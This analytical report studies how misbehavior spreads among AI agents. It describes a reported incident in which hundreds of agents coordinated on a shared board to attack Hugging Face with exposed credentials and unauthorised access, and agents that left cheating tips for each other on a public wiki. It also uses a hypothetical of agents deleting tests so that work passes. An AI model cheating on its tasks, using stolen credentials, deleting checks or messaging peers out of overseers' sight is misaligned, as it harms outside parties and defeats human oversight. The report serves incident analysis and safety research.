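The attack began slowly. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced it and posted the result. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% that day. The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly.

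A broadcast can explain this timing, but the weights and the impossible tasks cannot, since both were the same the day before. Hundreds of agents changed what they were working on after others posted a result they could use. Later, agents that took on coordinating roles assigned others to particular parts of the attack, so the influence that began as a broadcast also spread through chains.

The messages gave agents the means to act as well as reasons to act. According to OpenAI, one agent on GPT-5.6 used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset on Hugging Face. Without the board, it would have had to obtain the credential some other way. The test for a named instance asks whether the agent would have acted by a given time if no other agent's output had reached it. Here the answer is fairly clearly no, so contagion contributed to this act. It probably also crossed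 between models with different weights, since most of the board's users ran on the research model.

The messages' effect on what agents were willing to do is harder to determine. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 helping their peers.

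The shared trigger seems to explain these numbers better, because most of the reasons concerned problems with the agents' own tasks. But the interest in the scorer had a mixed origin. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. This mistake came partly from a paper about the benchmark, which many could read separately, and partly from what the agents told each other. The founder, for example, passed it on to its successor.

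One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cites both a shared trigger (the impossible task) and contagion (its peers' conduct), which fits the graph of a primed message. But either one alone might have been enough, and the reason a model writes down may not be the one that determined its action.

Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may have been easier to influence because the board justified what they were doing anyway. An impossible task could affect an agent twice, first by leading it to the board and then by making it more receptive to what it read there. The graph of a primed message includes only the second effect, so for this incident it needs another arrow from the trigger to the agent's exposure.

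In a few cases, messages clearly pressed an agent to act against its own inclination. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task but might help the others, and then tried to put it off. Another agent urged it to keep its promise. In its reasoning, the first agent weighed the budget it would lose against fairness to the group and favored going ahead, although METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

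Messages could also prevent misconduct. An agent considered emailing a stranger to get access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. A graph of the incident therefore needs arrows for influence that stops an act as well as influence that causes one. Another agent judged from what it saw, without such advice, that the activity was malicious and stayed out of the attack.

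The attack lost most of its participants at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an external process probably ended them. If so, the agents stopped because of a shared trigger. Activity then declined, but the decline does not show how much the attack depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary participants stopped at the same time.

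### The part played by shared weights

The agents on the board often understood each other's messages immediately, even when the messages seemed to lack necessary context. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. If so, shared weights helped the contagion by making terse messages easier to understand. The suggestion is plausible, but nobody has tested whether a very different model would have understood the messages less well.

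A text search for contact with the main board found 1,074 agents on the research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model, about 665 of its 1,074 agents joined (62%), compared with about 35 of Sol's 122 (29%). This comparison is rough because it relies on rounded figures, and the two groups may have had different budgets or starting times.

If the gap is real, it suggests that the weights modified the board's effect, as the thesis predicts. But agents on the research model may have been quicker to join any ambitious project, whoever proposed it, so the gap does not show that they responded more to messages because copies of themselves had written them. Sol agents also joined, so identical weights were not necessary.

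### Missing comparisons

The most useful comparison would be a run with the same model, tasks and budgets but no way for the agents to communicate. METR's report contains no such run, and the investigators could not do one because they had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

The agents that never found the board can't supply the missing evidence either. METR's main set of transcripts omits them because the search that produced it selected agents for their contact with the board. Even with a complete set, simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the total, far below the 90% found among established users of the board. But if only agents already inclined to cheat went looking for a board, most of the willing attackers would be found there even if the messages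 had persuaded none of them.

Some evidence shows that single agents could take serious steps without encouragement. In May, an agent in training used someone else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file it needed. OpenAI's account mentions no message that prompted this. On July 9, two agents independently gained the same unauthorised access to the system around their test environment. It is much more doubtful that hundreds of agents acting separately would have attacked the same company within a few days, since the agents relied on each other's discoveries.

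The quality of the analysis is another limit. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They found that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Because the analyzing agents shared weights with some of the attackers, they may have overlooked the same things those attackers did.

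The order of events is also partly a reconstruction, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. In a check against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by much more, one by about nine hours. These errors matter little for the difference between the first mailbox and the first clear copy, but when two agents had the same idea within minutes of each other, an analyst may be unable to tell a merger from a chain.

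### Confluence, two pathways and an epidemic

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led other models away from their goals. The impossible tasks correspond to a shared trigger, the persistence to a disposition in the weights, and the messages to contagion. OpenAI also calls the combination rare, which is harder to accept because agents had been building improvised boards since May and built several more in July.

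Under Anderson's two pathways, the chains and broadcasts count as agent-agent spread, and the impossible tasks count as environment-agent spread. The board is harder to classify because it was part of the agents' shared environment, yet agents had written everything on it. On July 19, for example, agents on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups of agents had different weights and never had to run at the same time. This was contagion in origin, but a firm that monitored only live conversations between agents would have missed it.

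Anderson also argues that rogue groups that survive removal attempts will tend to be the more persistent ones, and cites the board's return after the wipe. The argument may hold for groups that survive with their members or messages intact. The July boards can be explained without it, because new agents with a similar disposition and the same kind of task could have started again from nothing.

Anderson's broader warning has better support. Even if a model has no lasting hidden goal, many copies could still fail together if they can become misaligned in similar contexts. The Hugging Face attackers need not have planned anything before they received their tasks.

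Wu and colleagues compare such incidents to an epidemic with three processes. In "accidental mutation", an agent starts to misbehave without having received an unsafe message, and becomes a seed. In contagion, other agents receive its strategy and adopt it. In recovery, an affected agent corrects itself, though their formal model also counts agents stopped from outside. They also separate exposure from adoption, and this distinction fits the agent that saw the attack but did not join it.

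Their term "mutation" fits the incident less well, because it suggests seeds that are rare and unrelated. Impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to look for a way to cheat, and training may have given all of them the same inclination. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster, but their basic formula for the chance of a seed treats each opportunity as independent. If a shared trigger had produced many seeds, blocking communication would still leave many agents each trying to cheat alone.

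Wu and colleagues also ask how agents come to meet on the same board. The agents may have a hidden channel, have received common inputs, or have found the board independently, and the meeting alone does not show which. For the main July board, METR's transcripts provide much of the answer. Agents looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of other agents in the store they all used and then found the messages, so no further hidden channel is needed to explain how they met.

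Such channels could still exist elsewhere. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that one tool's default configuration let information pass between environments that looked separate, while another tool's default blocked the equivalent path. Contagion would therefore be possible in some tests, but the finding doesn't show that it has occurred there. In their own experiment with inherited transcripts, they controlled what each agent read but studied only a single handover. The Hugging Face records contain many steps, but without that control.

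### The DseWiki episode

Agents from OpenAI had also been communicating on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone could edit. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which shared tips for cheating on their tasks. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The company confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, and called it a case of misalignment.

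*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents began posting there on May 24. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, then stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in July. Their messages suggest that their tasks had a time limit and that they left answers for each other to save time. The time limit was thus a shared trigger, and each posted answer was a broadcast to whoever read it. The sudden stop also looks like the result of a shared trigger, since the researchers think OpenAI shut the agents down.

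How so many agents found the same obscure wiki is still an open question. Willison suggests that training may have built its location into the model, so that later agents had it from the start. This would be a clear case of the training route. But similar tasks may also have led copies to search in the same way and choose the same site. Copies can easily make the same choice, as did the agents in Anthropic's experiment that picked the same name for their work.

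OpenAI could test Willison's suggestion with its records. If the wiki's address appeared in an agent's context before the agent first visited the site, an instruction, a search result or a message could have supplied it. If not, the address must have come from the weights. It could have got there through reinforcement learning or, because the wiki is public, through ordinary training text. To tell these apart, OpenAI would also have to give the same tasks to a version of the model saved before the agents discovered the wiki. If only the later version went straight to the site, reinforcement learning would be the best explanation.

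A memorised address would not explain all of the agents' activity. Fortune (2026) reports that rogue OpenAI agents reached 12 more websites, and that researchers attribute this activity to a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. One of the researchers said that the agents had tried a variety of venues and many different approaches. A general habit of looking for places to leave messages would explain that variety better than knowledge of one wiki would. The habit could have come from training, or each group could have developed it independently when its tasks gave it a reason to.

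## Apportioning an outcome among trigger, message and weights

The July attack had several causes. If someone said it was 60% contagion, they could mean that blocking the messages would have prevented 60% of the misconduct, that 60% of the attackers joined because of another agent, or that a fair division would assign 60% of the blame to the messages. These three percentages can differ widely for the same set of failures.

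### Percentages that overlap

Suppose the firm with the coding agents measures how often an agent deletes a test in four situations:

| | No note | Note recommending deletion |
|---|---:|---:|
| All tests sound | 1% | 5% |
| One test broken | 10% | 60% |

Among agents that have both the broken test and the note, 60% delete a test. Only 5% would have done so if the tests had been sound, so repairing the broken test prevents 55 of every 60 deletions, or 92%. Removing the note instead prevents 50 of every 60, or 83%. Epidemiologists call the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given factor the *attributable fraction*, and here the two fractions add up to 175%.

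The total exceeds 100% because both fractions count many of the same deletions. Take 100 agents with both inputs, 60 of which delete a test, and suppose that neither input ever stops an agent from deleting one. Ten of these agents would have deleted a test with the broken test alone and five with the note alone. One would have done so with neither input and belongs to both groups, so at most 14 would have deleted a test without both inputs. At least 46 needed both, and either repairing the test or removing the note would have prevented their deletions. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a similar case in which 21 of 35 people fall ill only because they both smoke and work with asbestos. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases, and removing asbestos prevents 25.

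The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976 that a disease occurs once a set of *component causes* is complete, much like the combinations of conditions in Mackie's account. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses this model to show that the percentages of cases due to different causes can add up to any amount, because one case can have several causes. Its example is a dispute from the 1970s. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had suggested that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancers. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so many cases that far less than 40% was left, which wrongly assumed that each case has only one cause. A firm that has traced 92% of its deletions to a broken test would make the same mistake if it concluded that notes can explain at most 8%.

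Attributable fractions can also add up to too little. Suppose either input alone raised the rate to 60%, and having both left it there. Removing only the note or repairing only the test would then prevent no deletions, because the remaining input would keep the rate at 60%. Both fractions would be zero, although 59 of every 60 deletions required at least one of the inputs. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, warn that redundancy can make a true cause of disease look as if it were not a cause, and think that some redundancy is always present. A firm that tried each remedy separately could conclude that neither the test nor the note mattered.

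The deadline can also affect whether an outcome counts as an excess case. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses Greenland and Robins's distinction between excess cases and etiologic cases. An excess case would not have occurred during the period without the factor. In an etiologic case, the factor helped to make the disease occur when it did, even if the person would have fallen ill later anyway. If a note only makes a deletion happen an hour earlier, the deletion is an etiologic case, but it is not an excess case if the period runs until evening.

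For the fleet as a whole, the fractions also depend on how many agents encounter each input. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents have both the broken test and the note, 200 have only the broken test, 100 have only the note, and 600 have neither. On average, 91 of them delete a test. Removing every note would prevent 54 of these deletions, or 59%, and repairing the test would prevent 73, or 80%. Someone could report the 59% as "60% contagion", but if every agent had both inputs, removing the notes would prevent 83% of deletions, even though no agent would have become more susceptible.

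### Why interacting causes have no separate amounts

When causes interact, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one lays the bricks while the other mixes the mortar, it would make no sense to compare the volumes of bricks and mortar.

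An outcome is easy to divide among its causes when their contributions add up. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in a 1988 essay on apportioning causal responsibility, gave the example of forces in Newtonian physics, each of which contributes its own part of an object's acceleration. The coding agents' failures would add up in this way if 14% of the agents with both inputs failed. One percentage point would occur anyway, nine would come from the broken test and four from the note. Repairing the test would prevent 64% of the deletions, removing the note would prevent 29%, and the other 7% would still occur, for a total of 100%. But the actual rate is 60%, and the additional 46 points arise only when an agent has both inputs. The four rates give no basis for dividing those points between the two inputs.

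Lewontin distinguishes this problem from finding out which of two alternative causes was at work. If an agent met only the broken test or only the note, the firm can tell whether contagion or common cause was at work by checking what the agent read. If the agent met both, the question is how the two causes worked together, and the answer need not be one or the other.

The same goes for the weights. Rothman and Greenland borrow an example about yellow shanks, which some fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and considers it genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and considers the trait environmental. Every bird with yellow shanks needed both the genes and the corn, so 100% of cases are attributable to each. A regulator that compares models and a firm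 that runs only one can disagree in the same way. If another model would have failed 1% of the time in all four situations, using it would have prevented 98% of the deletions among agents with both inputs, which brings the total with the earlier 92% and 83% to 273%.

Researchers often respond to this difficulty by dividing up the variation between individuals instead of the outcome. This method, the analysis of variance, gives shares that do add up to 100%, but Lewontin objects that they describe only one population at one time. Suppose half the agents have the broken test and, independently, half have the note. The broken test then accounts for 45% of the variance in the agents' chances of failing, the note for 32%, and their interaction for 23%. If 90% of the agents have the broken test, the note's share rises to 79% and the test's falls to 14%, even though every agent would respond to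 each input as before. The weights account for none of the variance in either case because they are the same in every agent.

A factor's share of the variance doesn't show what would happen if the firm eliminated variation in that factor. In the fleet where half the agents have the broken test, giving it to all of them would eliminate that variation but raise the variance in their chances of failing by about 10%, because the note makes much more difference to an agent that has the broken test.

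Lewontin also warns that a large share for genes does not mean changing the environment would be useless. A simple environmental change can alter even a trait that is completely heritable in a population. Similarly, in Ozer and Nti's experiment, models with different weights cheated at very different rates under the same instructions, yet adding one sentence to the instructions stopped all the cheating. Northcott likewise considers the analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

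### Shapley shares

Anyone who needs to divide the excess can still do so consistently with the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If the broken test comes first, it raises the failure rate from 1% to 10%, or by nine percentage points. If it comes after the note, it raises the rate from 5% to 60%, or by 55 points. The average is 32. The note adds four points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, for an average of 27. Together the two shares equal the whole 59-point increase from 1% to 60%. By this measure, contagion through the note accounts for 27 of the 59 points, or 46% of the increase.

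The Shapley value also handles redundancy sensibly. If either input alone raised the rate to 60%, each would get 29.5 points, whereas their attributable fractions would both be zero. But with two causes, it always splits the interaction evenly, so the test and the note each get 23 of the 46 points that require both. This even split is a convention, and no experiment could show that the note's correct share is 23 points rather than 10 or 40.

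The firm can count the weights as a third cause only if it specifies another model to compare them with. Suppose that other model would fail 1% of the time in every situation. The three causes can be added in six orders. In two of them the weights come last and add all 59 percentage points, since neither the test nor the note has any effect without them. In one order the weights come after the test but before the note and add nine points. In another they come after the note but before the test and add four. In the remaining two they come first and add nothing. Their average contribution is (59 + 59 + 9 + 4) / 6, or about 21.8 points.

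| Causes listed and alternative model | Broken test | Note | Weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test and note only | 32.0 | 27.0 | not listed |
| All three; the other model fails at 1% throughout | 19.8 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| All three; the other model ignores broken tests but fails at 5% with a note | 19.8 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| All three; the other model is just as susceptible | 32.0 | 27.0 | 0 |

The agents behave the same way in every row, but the weights receive the largest share when the firm compares its model with one that resists everything, and none when the other model is no better. A company that sells the model could therefore reduce its share of the blame by comparing it with a weak competitor.

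The list of causes matters just as much. A note can spread the failure only if an agent writes it and other agents have access to the folder. If the firm leaves out the weights and lists writing the note and sharing the folder as separate causes, each gets 17.3 points and the broken test gets 24.3. Contagion's share rises from 46% to 59%, overtaking the broken test, only because the firm described one route as two steps.

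### Counting seeds and transmitted failures

So far, each agent has either had the note or not, but in a real outbreak failures lead to more notes, which lead to more failures. Suppose 20 agents each delete a test on their own, and each deletion sets off an average of R = 0.8 more. The first 20 deletions lead to 16 more, those lead to 12.8, and so on, for an average total of 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100. Since 80 of the 100 were transmitted, it would be natural to call this 80% contagion.

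Blocking every message would prevent the 80 copied deletions. Preventing the 20 seeds would prevent all 100, because the others would have had nothing to copy. So if a broken test led to all the seeds, 100% of the deletions are attributable to the test and 80% to contagion. The Shapley value instead averages what each factor adds with and without the other. The seeds add 20 deletions without transmission and 100 with it, so they get 60. Transmission adds none without seeds and 80 with them, so contagion's share is 40%.

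A count of transmitted failures is also a poor guide to the effect of measures that only partly work. If the firm cuts R from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected total falls from 100 deletions to about 33, while halving the number of seeds reduces it only to 50. Halving R prevents about 67 deletions, most of what blocking transmission completely would prevent, because each deletion avoided early in a chain also avoids the later ones it would have caused.

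The count also has to put each agent in one of two columns. If an agent met the broken test, kept it, and then deleted it after reading a note, the count would record a transmitted failure, although the note might not have persuaded the agent if its tests had been sound. The firm could keep this information by separately counting agents that met the broken test and also read a note.

### When the trigger also produces the messages

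The calculations for the four situations assumed that whether an agent has the note doesn't depend on whether a test is broken. In practice, a broken test also fills the folder with notes, because agents that delete it write about it. The test then affects an agent both directly and through other agents' notes, and these notes are more persuasive to an agent that has the broken test. According to *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, traditional methods for separating direct from indirect effects assume there is no such interaction. Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition allows for the interaction and can be used to measure it separately.

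Suppose an agent finds a note 10% of the time when all the tests are sound and 70% of the time when one is broken. With the same four failure rates as before, the chance of a deletion is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4% when the tests are sound and 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45% when one is broken. Breaking a test therefore raises the chance by 43.6 points, which the method divides into four parts. The interaction is 60 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 46 points, which is how much the effect of both inputs together exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

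| Part of the broken test's effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---:|---:|
| The broken test without any note | 10 − 1 | 9.0 |
| Interaction with notes that agents would have found anyway | 46 × 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Interaction with the extra notes that the broken test led to | 46 × 0.6 | 27.6 |
| The extra notes without any interaction | 4 × 0.6 | 2.4 |

Contagion's share of the effect depends on which parts one includes. The extra notes alone account for 6%, everything that involves them accounts for 69%, and everything that would disappear if agents never found a note accounts for 79%. Readers can calculate each share from the table, where the largest part belongs to neither the test nor the notes alone.

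Estimating these parts from ordinary records requires strong assumptions. No unrecorded factor may affect any two of whether an agent has the broken test, whether it finds a note, and whether it deletes a test. The broken test must also not change anything else that affects both finding a note and deleting a test. This last assumption is doubtful for agents, because a broken test may keep an agent working longer, which could affect both.

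The firm could instead assign broken tests and notes at random and measure the four rates directly. It would then have to find out how often a broken test leads to a note in ordinary work, and assume that agents that find a note because of a broken test respond to it much as other agents do.

The weights are not one of the four parts. According to the guide, the method does not quantify effect modification, and every copy in a fleet has the same weights anyway. The firm can repeat the calculation for a different model and compare the two tables. For a model that fails 1% of the time in every situation, all four parts would be zero.

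### Contagion among company defaults

Economists have tried to separate contagion from common causes in a much larger set of records, on companies that default on their debts. These defaults come in clusters, perhaps because a recession weakens many companies at once or because one company's default damages others.

Schwenkler (2021), in slides on a later study of loan defaults, recounts how common causes alone did not fully explain why company defaults cluster. In 2007, Das and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that known features of companies and the economy were enough to explain the clustering. In 2009, Duffie and colleagues added a hidden factor that affects all companies at the same time, which economists call *frailty*. *Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) found that even this was not enough for US companies, and reported strong evidence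 of contagion. Once the model allowed for both contagion and common factors, the remaining clustering was insignificant.

Their model lets a company's chance of defaulting depend on its own finances, the state of the economy, the hidden factor, and when other companies defaulted. It can therefore detect contagion from the timing of defaults, without a record of which company harmed which. In related work, Giesecke, Spiliopoulos and Sowers (2013) describe the impact of a default as fading with time. A hidden factor that rises and falls with the economy need not follow this pattern.

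The conclusion still depends on the model's assumption that the hidden factor is the same for every company at a given moment. Schwenkler considers it an open question how much of the apparent contagion a model with different hidden factors for different groups could explain. Similarly, if we modeled the whole fleet of coding agents with one hidden failure rate, we could mistake a broken test in the payment system for contagion among the payment agents.

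The hidden factor may also include some contagion. Schwenkler notes that economists now often interpret it as the spread of information: when one company gets into trouble, investors become wary of others, which then find it harder to borrow. A model that treats the whole factor as a common cause would understate contagion's share.

Schwenkler keeps both explanations in the model for a practical reason. Models without the hidden factor tended to underestimate credit risk in years they had not been fitted to, while models without contagion produced forecasts that were too spread out. A bank can use this finding without knowing what percentage of defaults is due to contagion.

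*Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) calculated percentages from the number of defaults that the rating agency Moody's recorded each year from 1920 to 2023. It compared two models of contagion, both of which let the underlying default rate vary from year to year. In the cumulative model, every company that defaults on its own may bring down others, so more initial defaults cause more contagion. In the threshold model, a single infectious default brings down every company that is not immune, and further ones make no difference.

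In the cumulative model, contagion contributed 9% of the observed variance in yearly defaults, and the changing default rate contributed 57.5%. In the threshold model, contagion contributed almost nothing, and the changing default rate contributed 147%. The last figure exceeds 100% because Mori divides each contribution by the observed variance, and the threshold model predicts more variance than was observed.

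The cumulative model fitted the data better, so the 9% estimate has more support than the estimate of zero, but it still assumes one particular form of contagion. It also doesn't contradict the strong evidence for contagion from Azizpour and colleagues, whose method relies on the order of defaults within a year, which yearly totals leave out. Contagion may clearly affect when defaults happen and still account for little of the difference between good and bad years.

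### Toxic replies on Chirper.ai

A more direct comparison comes from Chirper.ai, a social network on which only AI agents post. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, collected about 10.4 million posts and comments by some 75,000 agents and analysed the English ones. They used a program to score each text for toxicity and counted the highest-scoring 10% as toxic. They then tried to separate toxic replies influenced by other agents' posts from spontaneous ones.

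Coppolillo and colleagues calculated two rates for each agent. The *influence-driven response rate* is the number of toxic replies it wrote to toxic posts, divided by the number of toxic posts it replied to. The *spontaneous response rate* is the share of its toxic replies that were to harmless posts. Across agents, the two rates were negatively correlated (−0.814). The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off in which agents that react strongly to toxic posts tend to be less toxic on their own.

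At least part of this correlation follows from the definitions. Suppose two agents each reply to 100 toxic and 100 harmless posts, and each writes ten toxic replies to the harmless ones. The steady agent writes ten toxic replies to the toxic posts, and the reactive agent writes 40. Their influence-driven rates are 10% and 40%, and their spontaneous rates are 50% and 20%. The reactive agent appears much less spontaneous, even though both agents treat harmless posts the same way, because its 30 extra toxic replies raise its influence-driven rate and lower its spontaneous rate.

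The influence-driven rate is also misleading on its own. It is 10% for the steady agent, even though that agent is equally toxic whatever it reads, so the posts apparently don't influence it. A better measure would subtract the rate of toxic replies to harmless posts from the rate of toxic replies to toxic ones. The difference is zero for the steady agent and 30 percentage points for the reactive one.

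Even that difference would show influence only if the agents' choice of posts was unrelated to their own toxicity. Each agent on Chirper.ai follows a description written by a human user, and an agent described as abusive may both seek out abusive posts and reply abusively to them. This is the same confounding through context that can make deletions seem to spread through folders. Coppolillo and colleagues also pooled agents running on ten different models, so their two rates do not separate the effect of an agent's description from that of its weights.

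The study may also have made the opposite error and counted some cases of contagion as seeds. The researchers could see which post an agent replied to, but not what else it had read. If an agent read ten toxic posts without replying and then insulted whoever wrote a harmless one, the study would count the insult as spontaneous. Coppolillo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure may explain some of the apparently spontaneous toxicity.

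The number of toxic posts an agent had replied to was alone enough to predict, with about 87% accuracy, whether it would write more than a few toxic replies. This could be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't measure contagion, because agents that comment more often have more opportunities both to see toxic posts and to write toxic replies. The chance of toxic replies also rose with the number of harmless posts an agent had answered, although less steeply.

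### What to report instead of one percentage

A firm that controls its own agents can do better than either of these studies, because it can record what each agent read and test what happens when it removes something. Its incident report should give the failure rate and number of agents in each of the four situations, as well as the numbers of seeds, of transmitted failures, and of failed agents that had met both the trigger and a message. If the firm attributes any part of the outcome to the weights, it should name the other model and report how that model failed in the same situations.

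The most useful figures for deciding what to fix are the numbers of failures that the remedies would have prevented, separately and together. In the fleet with 91 deletions, repairing the test would have prevented 73 and removing the notes 54. Doing both would have prevented 81, because either remedy alone would have prevented the same 46. Once the firm has repaired the test, removing the notes would prevent only eight more deletions in a similar fleet, which the firm could not have learned from the 59% figure for contagion. Closing the folder may therefore not be worth the inconvenience.

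These numbers also depend on when the test is repaired, since a late repair leaves the earlier notes in the folder. If broken tests lead to notes, as they usually would, the firm also has to count the effect of the notes that a repair would have prevented, so repairing the test before the agents start would prevent more than 73 deletions.

Half of the basic table is missing for the July attack because nobody did a comparison run without communication. Until someone does, any percentage attributed to contagion would depend on a guess about how many of the agents would have attacked on their own.

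A single percentage is sometimes reasonable. If the causes don't interact, as in the case where both inputs together lead to a failure rate of 14%, the attributable fractions and the Shapley value agree, so the division isn't arbitrary. A single attributable fraction is also fine when the firm has only one decision to make. "Without the note, 83% of these deletions would not have happened" is clear, as long as nobody infers that the other causes account for 17%. A firm could also track one measure from month to month, provided it always uses the same calculation and the mix of tasks stays similar.

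The best argument for a single set of shares that adds up to 100% is that someone may have to divide the cost of the damage. If the firm, the company that trained the model and whoever wrote the broken test are all liable, a court cannot make them pay 273% of that cost. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* considers whether courts could apportion legal responsibility by comparing causes, starting from the many things people can mean when they call one cause more important than another. The Shapley value would at least treat the parties consistently. It is the only rule under which the shares always add up to the total, causes with interchangeable effects get equal shares, causes with no effect get nothing, and each cause's share of a combined loss is the sum of its shares of the separate losses.

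The parties would still have to agree on the list of causes and on the alternative to each, preferably in a contract signed before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, the company that trained the model would want to compare it with a weak competitor, and the author of the broken test would want to list the note and the folder separately. Their agreement would be a fair way to share the cost, but the shares need not match how much any one remedy would have prevented.
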